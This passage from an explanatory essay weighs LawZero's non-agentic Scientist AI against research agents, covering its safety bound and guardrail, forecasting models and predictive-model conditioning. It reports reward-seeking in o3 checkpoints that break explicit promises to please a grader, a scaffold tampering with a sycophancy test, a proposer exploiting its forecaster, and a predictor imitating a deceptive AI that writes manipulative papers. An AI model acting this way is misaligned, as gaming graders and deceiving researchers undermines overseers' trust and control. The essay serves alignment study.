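Under the proposal, people would still have to set up experiments, start them and fix them when they fail. Agents have their clearest advantage over question-answerers on these tasks, and by Amdahl's law the tasks would limit how much Scientist AI could speed up research. If better choices of experiments halved the number a project needs, the project could go at most twice as fast, as long as each experiment took as much human time as before. An agent that halved the human time per experiment could have the same effect. A group that used both could go up to four times as fast, because the two improvements would multiply.

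The problem is worse in other sciences. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that mathematicians can often check a candidate solution with almost no effort, whereas every biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik proposes a different division of work from LawZero's. AI systems would reason about hypotheses for days or months and keep reviewing them as results came in, while scientists chose the experiments. Zitnik expects this to require agentic methods that can learn from sparse and delayed feedback. Most alignment experiments run on computers, so they are quicker than laboratory work, but training a model is still much slower than checking a proof.

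The proposal mentions simulation as an alternative to running an experiment. A simulation based on Scientist AI's own theories could show what each theory implies but would provide no new evidence about which one is true. To get that evidence, somebody has to test a real model. Once a researcher has approved the test, an ordinary script could start it, and the researcher would only have to step in if something went wrong.

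LawZero accepts that people might safely use agents with narrow abilities and a limited set of actions, such as one that operates drug discovery equipment, with Scientist AI checking their actions. An agent that runs and repairs one approved experiment would fit this description fairly well, although repairing research code takes broader skills than operating a single machine. If LawZero also accepted agents like this for research, its position would be close to Drexler's, which limits agents to bounded tasks.

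A fully automatic cycle, however, would be the kind of loop that turns a predictor into an agent. Even a cycle that includes people is in tension with LawZero's plan for consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of a system's outputs never influence how developers update or select it. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to learn from a fixed dataset, so that its outputs don't shape its later training, but in the research cycle its suggestions help determine which data people collect next. Researchers could avoid retraining it on these data by including new results in their questions, though this would become harder as the results accumulated.

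### What protein prediction shows

The proposal's best-known example of scientific progress without agents is protein structure prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It has saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work without choosing research questions or running experiments. This is good evidence that a predictor can contribute a lot to science.

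However, AlphaFold had advantages that alignment research mostly lacks. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, and its developers could check its predictions against measured structures. Biologists had also long agreed that the problem was important. Alignment researchers can collect plenty of data on how today's models behave in tests, but they have no large collection of cases in which a highly capable system did or did not turn against its developers. AlphaFold also answers only one type of question, so its success is weak evidence about whether a predictor could propose good theories or choose experiments in a field with little data.

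### LawZero by late 2026

LawZero began in June 2025 with US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and test the main components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). LawZero has had a staff of about 40, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told The Logic that this could grow to 100 within a year.

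LawZero's published work on Scientist AI consists mostly of designs and mathematical arguments. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his latest research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". In March, LawZero described the system as a work in progress and said it would test each component at increasing scale.

One study on LawZero's research page tested whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal computations. The researchers masked some of the numbers a model computes while reading a particular sentence, or added random noise to them, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families could all identify the sentence, often perfectly. After seeing examples, they could also learn to distinguish masking from noise. Developers sometimes use masking during training, so the study raises the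 possibility that a model could notice when it is being trained.

The study also included an informative experiment of the kind that Scientist AI is supposed to find. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, might have been learning the names of the disturbances entirely from the examples, or it might already have associated some names with the right disturbances. To test this, the researchers swapped the names in the examples. This should have made little difference if the model was only learning from the examples. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that it already associated each disturbance with the right name. The result is useful for alignment, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

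LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions could cause harm and blocks the ones that are too risky. A guardrail must make accurate predictions about proposed actions, but it doesn't need to come up with new theories or experiments, so its success would support only part of the case for Scientist AI as a research tool.

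## LawZero's safety argument for a non-agentic predictor

People who use Scientist AI to propose experiments or to screen the actions of other systems need to know that it has no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can train a capable predictor without giving it goals. They also prove that, under several assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

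### Why training on outcomes might produce goals

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. Explicit agency comes from code that people can read, such as a loop that keeps prompting a model until a task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. LawZero blames it on the two main stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate text by people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for acting effectively. LawZero cites several cases in which agents deceived people or got around restrictions, but concedes that studies of such cases often do not identify the cause.

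Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide more direct evidence. To measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking if the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one then behave identically.

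Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it.

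| Version of o3 | If the grader rewards finishing | If the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents probably made both copies reason more about honesty, so the difference between their rates is more informative than either rate alone. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed little over the run. This suggests that training had made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to any preference they had read about.

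Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to favour reward-seeking because it scores well in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards can help with nearly all tasks, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps with only a few. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

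*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Its simplest form is:

change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward vary together. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that involves reasoning about the grader rises to 12% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after 20. This happens even if the reasoning doesn't cause the success. But if the reasoning never occurs, training can't reinforce it.

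This fits LawZero's account, in which models first pick up traces of goal-directed behaviour through imitation and reinforcement learning then spreads them. It also suggests that, instead of building a non-agentic predictor, developers could remove an unwanted trait before reinforcement learning starts, or change their graders so that the trait is no longer associated with high reward. Højmark and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as a model that does what its developers intend.

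The effect may not be general, however. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. A model can also be sensitive to a grader without having a lasting goal that it would pursue when no grader is present. So the evidence shows that training on results can produce unintended dispositions, but not that it must. LawZero's safety argument also depends on the claim that training without such rewards does *not* produce goals, which experiments on reinforcement learning can't establish.

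### Two kinds of statement

LawZero's first safeguard is contextualization, which attaches a source to each claim in the training data. For example, a flat-earth website's claim that the Earth accelerates upwards would become the true statement that the website made this claim. Bengio and colleagues would exempt only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements, which they would write in a separate factual form.

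The predictor is also trained to explain these records. When someone claims X, it must consider the truth of X as one possible reason for the claim, alongside others such as a wish to persuade. This trains it to judge claims that nobody has verified. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X. This matters for sycophancy because an accurate prediction of what a person would say can be flattery.

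Because the argument requires all the training data to be in these forms, LawZero would not build the predictor from an existing language model. It could still fine-tune one on contextualized data to test parts of the approach.

### Training that ignores consequences

The second safeguard is consequence-invariant training, which keeps the real-world effects of the predictor's answers out of both its training and the choice of which version to keep. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, and the training ignores the consequences of their answers. If the developer then lets researchers use each version for a month and keeps the one whose advice leads to the most publications, the developer would still be selecting for influence over researchers.

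The predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it for predicting them wrongly, but not for causing one outcome instead of another. Developers may also add the observed effects of its answers to the data for a later training run. This allows the research cycle in which its suggestions lead to new experiments, but also lets one version's advice affect what the next one learns. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has arranged the data to cause a harmful result, and they do not analyse such attacks.

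One of LawZero's examples shows why accuracy alone does not make a predictor safe. A counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +10 while making only correct forecasts.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Nothing in the data distinguishes +10 from −10, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them alike. But a predictor that always pushed the counter back towards zero would also treat them alike, so the definition does not exclude it. The protection is strongest when many possible outcomes are interchangeable, and real outcomes, such as a laboratory getting more or less funding, are rarely as symmetrical as +10 and −10.

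The predictor would also have no memory between queries. Each answer would depend only on the current question and its context, so the predictor couldn't carry a plan from one query to the next by itself. In a long research project, the surrounding code would have to supply a record of earlier work with each question. That record would serve as memory, but people could read and edit it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

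The counter is a simple case of performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose a laboratory asks how likely a project is to succeed and assigns more staff to projects with better forecasts. If the chance of success is 30% plus half the forecast, a forecast of 60% is right, since 30% plus half of 60% is 60%. Bengio and colleagues require this kind of consistency, so a released forecast *q* must equal the predictor's own estimate of the outcome after accounting for people seeing *q*.

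Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct if released. If the laboratory cancels every project whose forecast chance of success is below 50%, and 80% of the others succeed, then forecasts of 0% and 80% are both correct, and the choice between them determines whether the project goes ahead. A predictor whose training rewarded accuracy after release would learn to choose 0%, because its average squared error would be zero, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 80%.

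Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive, but a system that only makes forecasts still needs a rule for choosing between possible futures. Bengio and colleagues assign the choice to the scaffold, the code around the predictor, which must be readable and follow explicit rules that people have audited. For example, it might choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no forecast is consistent, it can use the one that comes closest.

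### The guardrail

A guardrail checks each answer before the scaffold releases it. Developers specify a harmful event, such as a system escaping human oversight. The predictor estimates the probability *p* of this event in two cases, one where the scaffold releases the answer and one where it withholds it. The guardrail converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

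Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the probability of harm is 1% without the answer. An answer that raises it to 1.2% adds 0.18 to the log-odds, so the scaffold releases it. An answer that raises it to 2% adds 0.70, so the scaffold withholds it. An increase from 0.001% to 0.002% also adds about 0.7, so the scaffold would withhold that answer too, even though the harm remains very unlikely. For rare events, the guardrail's decision therefore depends on how many times more likely the answer makes the harm.

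Individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If 20 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds, the total increase is 2, which raises a 1% risk to 6.9%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. They assume but do not prove that the guardrail of an ideal predictor, one that draws exactly the right conclusions from its data, would stay within this limit. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This may be wrong in alignment research if, for example, the answer would have warned people about a flaw in a model they were about to release.

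### The bound and what it assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the risk of the harmful event beyond the limit for the whole deployment. Since the guardrail relies on the same predictor, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm often enough, or badly enough, for the harmful plan to succeed. Their main theorem is:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

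R_shell is defined using the predictors that random initialisation could produce before training. These are sorted into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share of dangerous predictors. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous, and training makes them at most 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the theorem's upper bound would be 100%, which is true of any probability.

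The proof takes a few lines because it only averages over the bands. Showing that the two numbers are small is difficult, and nobody can calculate either of them in practice.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if C_bad exists | Proof |
| The ideal predictor is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Informal argument |
| Training does not make them much more common | Assumption, with an informal argument |
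| The ideal predictor's guardrail keeps total risk within the limit | Assumption |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumption, with suggested tests |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to winning a game of Go by chance. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, random play wins once in 10²⁰⁰ games. The July 2026 paper describes a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors independently occurs in 1% of predictors, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all.

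That tiny number depends on errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume. But one false belief could cause all 10,000 errors. If a predictor had learned that flattery never harms anyone, it might approve every flattering message, and predictors with that belief could be fairly common. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could fail if harmful errors coincide with changes to the predictor that barely affect its training loss.

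The number of errors also matters for alignment research, because a company might ask whether a new model is safe to release and act on one wrong answer. With the same 1% figure, one predictor in 100 would make such an error. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from isolated honest mistakes, so their argument gives much more assurance against a long campaign of deception than against bad advice on a single important question.

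The case for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. If no training signal favours harmful outcomes, dangerous predictors can become more common only through accidental correlations. But *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows that a trait can spread because it correlates with high reward, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. Scientist AI is rewarded for accurate prediction, so if networks that plan internally predict better, training could spread planning in the same way. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that systems able to solve hard scientific problems are likely to be near dangerous ones. The theorem does not refute that argument, because its assumption about C_bad already rules out a large effect of this kind.

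Bengio and colleagues suggest training predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence, since no experiment can sample enough predictors to confirm a share as small as one in 10²⁰. A fallback argument does not need C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal one, which is safe if its guardrail is adequate. However, this argument gives little assurance about any predictor that developers could realistically train.

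### Degrees of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that agency is a matter of degree, so critics may ask how anyone can prove that a predictor is not an agent. The theorem avoids this problem by setting a limit on harm instead of separating agents from non-agents. In his talk, Bengio also proposes measuring agency by how much information it takes to specify the actions that reliably achieve a goal. In his example, winning at Go would take about 664 bits, since 2⁶⁶⁴ is roughly 10²⁰⁰.

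This measure helps with extreme cases, but by the same reasoning, mild agency is not rare. A bias that takes five bits to specify would occur by chance in one predictor in 32. Such a bias might be a slight tendency to recommend experiments that create more work for the predictor. That would probably not cause a catastrophe, but it could waste researchers' time or distort their conclusions without exceeding the limit on harm.

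### Knowledge that stays hidden

A predictor might also have knowledge that does not appear in its answers. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Scientist AI's Explainer component writes out the statements an answer relies on, and the predictor assigns each a probability. These probabilities affect the answer, so training penalises explanations that only look plausible. But the network could still contain information it can't express in words, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem.

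Bengio replies that safety doesn't require a full solution. He argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the predictor's confident answers, even though it might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. A guardrail can deal with "unknown" answers by treating unknown risks as dangerous. The limitation matters more for research, because people would use the predictor to learn things they don't know.

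When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the predictor's statements would drift. For instance, "this model is honest" might come to mean "this model passes honesty tests". LawZero proposes checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These checks would catch many confusions, but perhaps not this one, because the two meanings agree in almost all the data researchers have. They would differ mainly for models that deceive their testers, which are the models for which a correct answer matters most.

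### Where the agency goes

A predictor with no goals doesn't search for papers, run code or repair experiments. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive system must do these things, and reply that people or explicit, audited scaffold code can supply the agency. The scaffold may use a tool if this makes the answer to the current question more accurate. The scaffold then adds the result to the question's context, which does not train the predictor to steer the world. Under these rules, a scaffold could look up earlier work on sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent to future work, and their proof does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

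If a scaffold repeatedly queries the predictor for the experiment that would best reduce a model's sycophancy, runs that experiment and feeds the result back, the whole system is an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not. LawZero and the supporters of agents then agree that automated research involves agency but disagree about where in the system it should be.

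Where the goal is stored could matter. In an ordinary research agent, training on results shapes the network that makes the plans, and nobody can read its goals directly. In LawZero's design, the goal is written in the code, so people can change it without retraining anything. The network that suggests the plans does not have the goal of making them succeed.

However, a plan supplied on request can be as dangerous as an action, and a readable goal does not guarantee a safe plan. The goal "reduce the sycophancy score" is easy to audit, but the most effective way to achieve it may be to tamper with the test. An honest predictor would correctly predict that tampering lowers the score. The guardrail would stop this plan only if the developers' definition of harm covered it. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment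 problem by itself, but that their own analysis can work with an imperfect definition.

A scaffold that searches for the best plan would be more likely to find flaws in both the definition and the guardrail. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, 100 of which are harmful, and the guardrail misses 1% of the harmful ones, so that one gets through on average. If that plan also has the lowest predicted sycophancy score, the scaffold will choose it. Bengio said in his talk that developers would have to design agents that do not exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, and that he had plans for this. The bound also doesn't cover people who deliberately use the predictor's answers to cause harm.

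LawZero's restrictions on learning could also make the scaffold less capable. Bengio and colleagues allow a learned component to choose tools, but want its training to reward better predictions rather than effects in the world. The predictor can learn how tools behave from records of past use, and a later version could learn from records of the system's own repairs to experiments. But training could not reward the predictor or the tool-choosing component for getting an experiment to work. If skill at repair depends on such rewards, LawZero's system would be weakest at running and repairing experiments, the part of alignment research that most needs an agent.

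## Language models that forecast research results

LawZero's predictor doesn't exist yet, but researchers can already train ordinary language models to forecast how experiments will turn out. Part of research taste is judging which ideas will work, and experiments can later confirm or refute these judgements. If models can learn from past results to make such judgements, a system that only answers questions could provide some of an experienced researcher's taste.

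### Predicting which idea works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). The ideas might be two methods of jailbreaking a chatbot (tricking it into ignoring its safety rules).

The team took pairs of ideas from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair had to be compared in the same paper, because results from different papers are often not comparable. A language model summarised each idea without its results. Papers tend to describe older rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the model summarised those methods from the papers that had introduced them. The idea that won on most of the benchmarks counted as the better one.

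The team trained GPT-4.1, which had already learned from text up to June 2024, on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 that people had checked against the original papers. A model could do well on this test by remembering the results, so every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024. The system could also search for related papers, but only ones from before that date.

The trained system chose correctly 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. These untrained models may have had some relevant knowledge, although Wen and colleagues describe their performance as random guessing. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, so a model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%.

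The team also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 pairs from their own areas, with five specialists for each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement.

The cleanest test used 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. Other researchers had spent over 100 hours testing each idea, and none of the results were online. The system was right in 21 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that its forecasting skill extends to new ideas.

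The system gives a verdict without reasons. When the team trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports more success with a much smaller model, which reached 77% on the paper's own test without reasons and 71% with them. But some versions gave poor reasons for correct answers. One tended to argue that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. People can't rely on such a forecaster's explanations to show when it is wrong, though they can check its record.

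### What a forecast is worth

Suppose researchers have 100 candidate methods for reducing sycophancy, 10 of which would work, and each test takes ten GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). If they test the candidates in random order, they need about 9.2 tests on average to find one that works.

Now suppose a forecaster compares each candidate with the existing method and is right with probability *a*, whether the candidate is good or bad. It will recommend about 10*a* of the good candidates and 90(1 − *a*) of the bad ones. If researchers test only the recommended candidates, the average number of tests they need is about:

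1 + 90(1 − *a*) ÷ 11*a*

| Accuracy | Recommended candidates | Good ones among them | Tests to find a good one | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50 | 5 | 9.2 | 92 |
| 64% | 39 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 56 |
| 77% | 28 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 34 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 1.9 | 19 |

A forecaster that is right 77% of the time would save almost two-thirds of the computing, even though most of the candidates it recommends would fail. At 64% accuracy, it would still save about 40%. People would also have fewer experiments to set up and repair, which makes a forecaster especially useful to a group that doesn't use agents.

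The calculation assumes that the forecaster's errors are independent. If the forecaster wrongly predicted that a whole family of methods would fail, and all ten good candidates belonged to that family, it would steer researchers away from all ten. The calculation also assumes that a test shows clearly whether a method works, which is true only of outcome-gradable tasks.

Forecasts have produced savings of this kind. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested them on sweeps, which are groups of training runs with different settings. Developers often stop most of the runs early and continue the ones in the lead. In pre-training sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run to continue after 20% of the training budget had been used. On average, the run it picked ended very close to the best run, and continuing it took at least a third less training than continuing the leaders.

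### Unfamiliar questions

The same forecasts did no better than picking the runs that were already ahead in sweeps of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This seriously limits their use in alignment research, since most attempts to fix a model's behaviour use one of these methods.

Forecasters can also lose accuracy outside the field they were trained on. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained on language processing scored between 46% and 49% on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. This is above the 25% expected from random answers but little better than GPT-5, which scored 46% without the extra training. A forecaster trained on ordinary machine learning could similarly lose accuracy on questions about alignment.

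Published work is also a biased sample, because researchers publish more of their successes than their failures. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict a machine-learning program's output before anyone runs it, keeps failed attempts in the training data to avoid a similar bias. A model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important ones to recognise.

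Companies could remedy the shortage of data on failed experiments by collecting their own. Conceptual alignment research is a harder case because it produces few results of any kind for a forecaster to learn from. To predict whether a method will still work on a model that deliberately misleads researchers, a forecaster can only extrapolate from weaker models, and researchers may have no safe way to check its prediction.

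### Finding ideas worth testing

If none of the 100 candidates is good, a forecaster cannot help. Its forecasts also don't show whether a successful experiment would matter, and the experiment most likely to succeed is often one that researchers can expect to learn little from.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to try to teach models which research matters. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, and 83.1% on papers from after the training period. They then trained another model to propose ideas, using a smaller version of the first as the judge. Three other language models chose its ideas over those it produced before this training about 80% of the time, but nobody carried out the research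 to see whether the ideas worked.

Citations partly measure popularity, so a model trained on them to judge research might have ranked another paper on the popular topic of preference training above Yang and colleagues' study of where sycophancy arises.

Models seem to have more trouble proposing good approaches than finding good topics. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals using only literature from before 2026, then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Models often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches.

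When experts reviewed a sample blind, the proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were not good ideas that people had missed. The gap between AI and human work was largest for expected success, the quality that a forecaster is supposed to predict. The six models included cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ideas that a model generated before any experiment also did badly.

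Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and they can learn from results along the way. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from running them. The model under test described each experiment in words, a second model wrote and ran the code, and the first model then read a report and decided what to try next. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight machine-learning problems. On the other seven, it reached a given score with less than half the compute the best human expert needed, although the margin of error is wide.

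This is good evidence that a model can supply much of a project's research taste without working on the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and write the code, and it did no better than when it worked through a separate coder. The model that chooses the experiments still makes many decisions in a row, but it describes each experiment in writing, so a person could approve each one before it ran.

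The problems all came with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them to make them more like fuzzy tasks. The computing advantage of Opus 5.0 over the human baseline then fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so it needed almost twice as much computing as the expert, who had seen the scores. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. They classified 540 solutions and found that none contained a truly new component.

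### Asking for a paper from the future

A more ambitious proposal would use prediction to generate the research ideas themselves. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine a language model that accurately predicts what text would appear in a given situation. Researchers could give it the date 2050 and the address of the Alignment Forum, a website where people post alignment research, and read the post it predicts. To predict that post accurately, the model would have to infer how the field is likely to develop.

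The wording of the prompt greatly changes what a model writes. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, as a paper with that title probably would. When they added that the text was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote as if it had a solution. A model might also treat a post dated 2050 as fiction written today. Developers could reduce this confusion by labelling the training data with dates and web addresses.

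Hubinger and colleagues worry most about which author the model attributes a paper to. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by programs by 2022. Similarly, a model may predict that a brilliant alignment paper was most likely written by an AI. If it also predicts that this AI is misaligned, an accurate prediction would be a paper designed to manipulate its readers. The model can write such a paper without bad intentions of its own, and its attempt could be dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent.

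The risk grows as the requested paper becomes less plausible. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deceptive AI already exists and would write whatever paper the researchers describe. If people had a 1 in 2 chance of writing that paper, the chance that the predicted author is the deceptive AI is only 0.2%. If people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing it, the figure rises to 91%, because the deceptive AI is a much better explanation for the paper.

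This leads to an awkward result. The method is safe if misaligned AI is unlikely to appear anyway, and dangerous if it is likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, none of which they find fully satisfactory:

| Remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | People can't state most of the answers they want in this form |
| Describe a world in which a disaster has delayed AI but safety researchers carry on | A deceptive AI might already exist and have faked the evidence |
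| Train only on older text and ask about the past | The model loses recent data and can answer fewer useful questions |
| Describe a world in which developers build AI by a safer method | People must already have a good idea of what that method is |
| Ask the model which requests are safe | The predicted author of this answer could also be an AI |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may remain, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
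| Split the research into many short tasks | People can't safely feed one answer into the next request |
| Ask only for what people could plausibly write | The model can't safely go far beyond human research |

The difficulty with short tasks also affects factored cognition, in which each answer builds on earlier ones. A year of research that appears overnight looks more like an AI's work, so each earlier answer from the model that is added to a request makes the request less plausible. Researchers could run separate requests in parallel instead. But if each request had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the model to imitate a deceptive AI, a thousand requests would produce one such answer on average.

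Hubinger and colleagues are most hopeful about requests that a capable group of people could fulfil. Such requests could still help greatly if the model predicted many years of good human work. However, AI writes more of the text that models learn from, including alignment research, than it did in 2023, so a model may be more likely to predict what an AI would write. LawZero's approach would avoid part of this problem because people would ask Scientist AI whether a claim is true instead of what an author would write.

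Even a trustworthy prediction would not replace experiments. A paper predicted for 2050 would describe experiments that nobody has run, and its results would be the model's guesses. The paper might contain an excellent idea, but researchers would still have to test it.

### Forecasters for agents

Agents can benefit from forecasts as much as people can. Chen and colleagues studied research agents that already rank several methods before training a model with one of them, and they suggest training forecasters like Wen's to help agents decide which expensive experiments to run. A good forecaster would make research without agents faster, but it would not necessarily narrow the gap with agentic research, because agents could use the same forecaster and also save the human time that each experiment takes.

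Lin, Wang and colleagues used a forecaster to train another model to propose experiments in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). They estimate that ordinary reinforcement learning could require running 25,600 proposed experiments and cost over $16 million. Instead, they gave GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real experiments, asked it to predict how much each new proposal would improve a small language model, and rewarded the proposer based on its predictions. On new tasks, the trained model's proposals produced more than twice the average improvement of GPT-6 Sol's proposals. The whole process used 200 real experiments and cost about $56,000.

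The forecaster was reliable only while real results kept correcting it. In a version where it received results from only the first 100 experiments, it initially identified the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of training, this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, because the proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposal that the forecaster overrated. One was a change to the training procedure that the forecaster predicted would help but that did harm. The proposer came to suggest this change in 79% of cases for one family of models.

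In the full method, Lin and colleagues regularly ran some of the forecaster's highest-rated proposals and showed it the results. The share of proposals containing the harmful change then fell to 8%, and the forecaster still ranked pairs correctly 61% of the time at the end. In the main version, they needed only three such batches, with about 100 runs in total. People could have approved and started batches like these without much delay, although Lin and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to write the code.

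## Agents that audit AI models for misbehaviour

An alignment audit is a search for unintended or hidden behaviour in a model, such as sycophancy, deception or a secret goal. Companies usually carry one out before they release a model. AI is used more routinely in auditing than in any other alignment task. Anthropic has used an automated tool called Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

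### From writing questions to following leads

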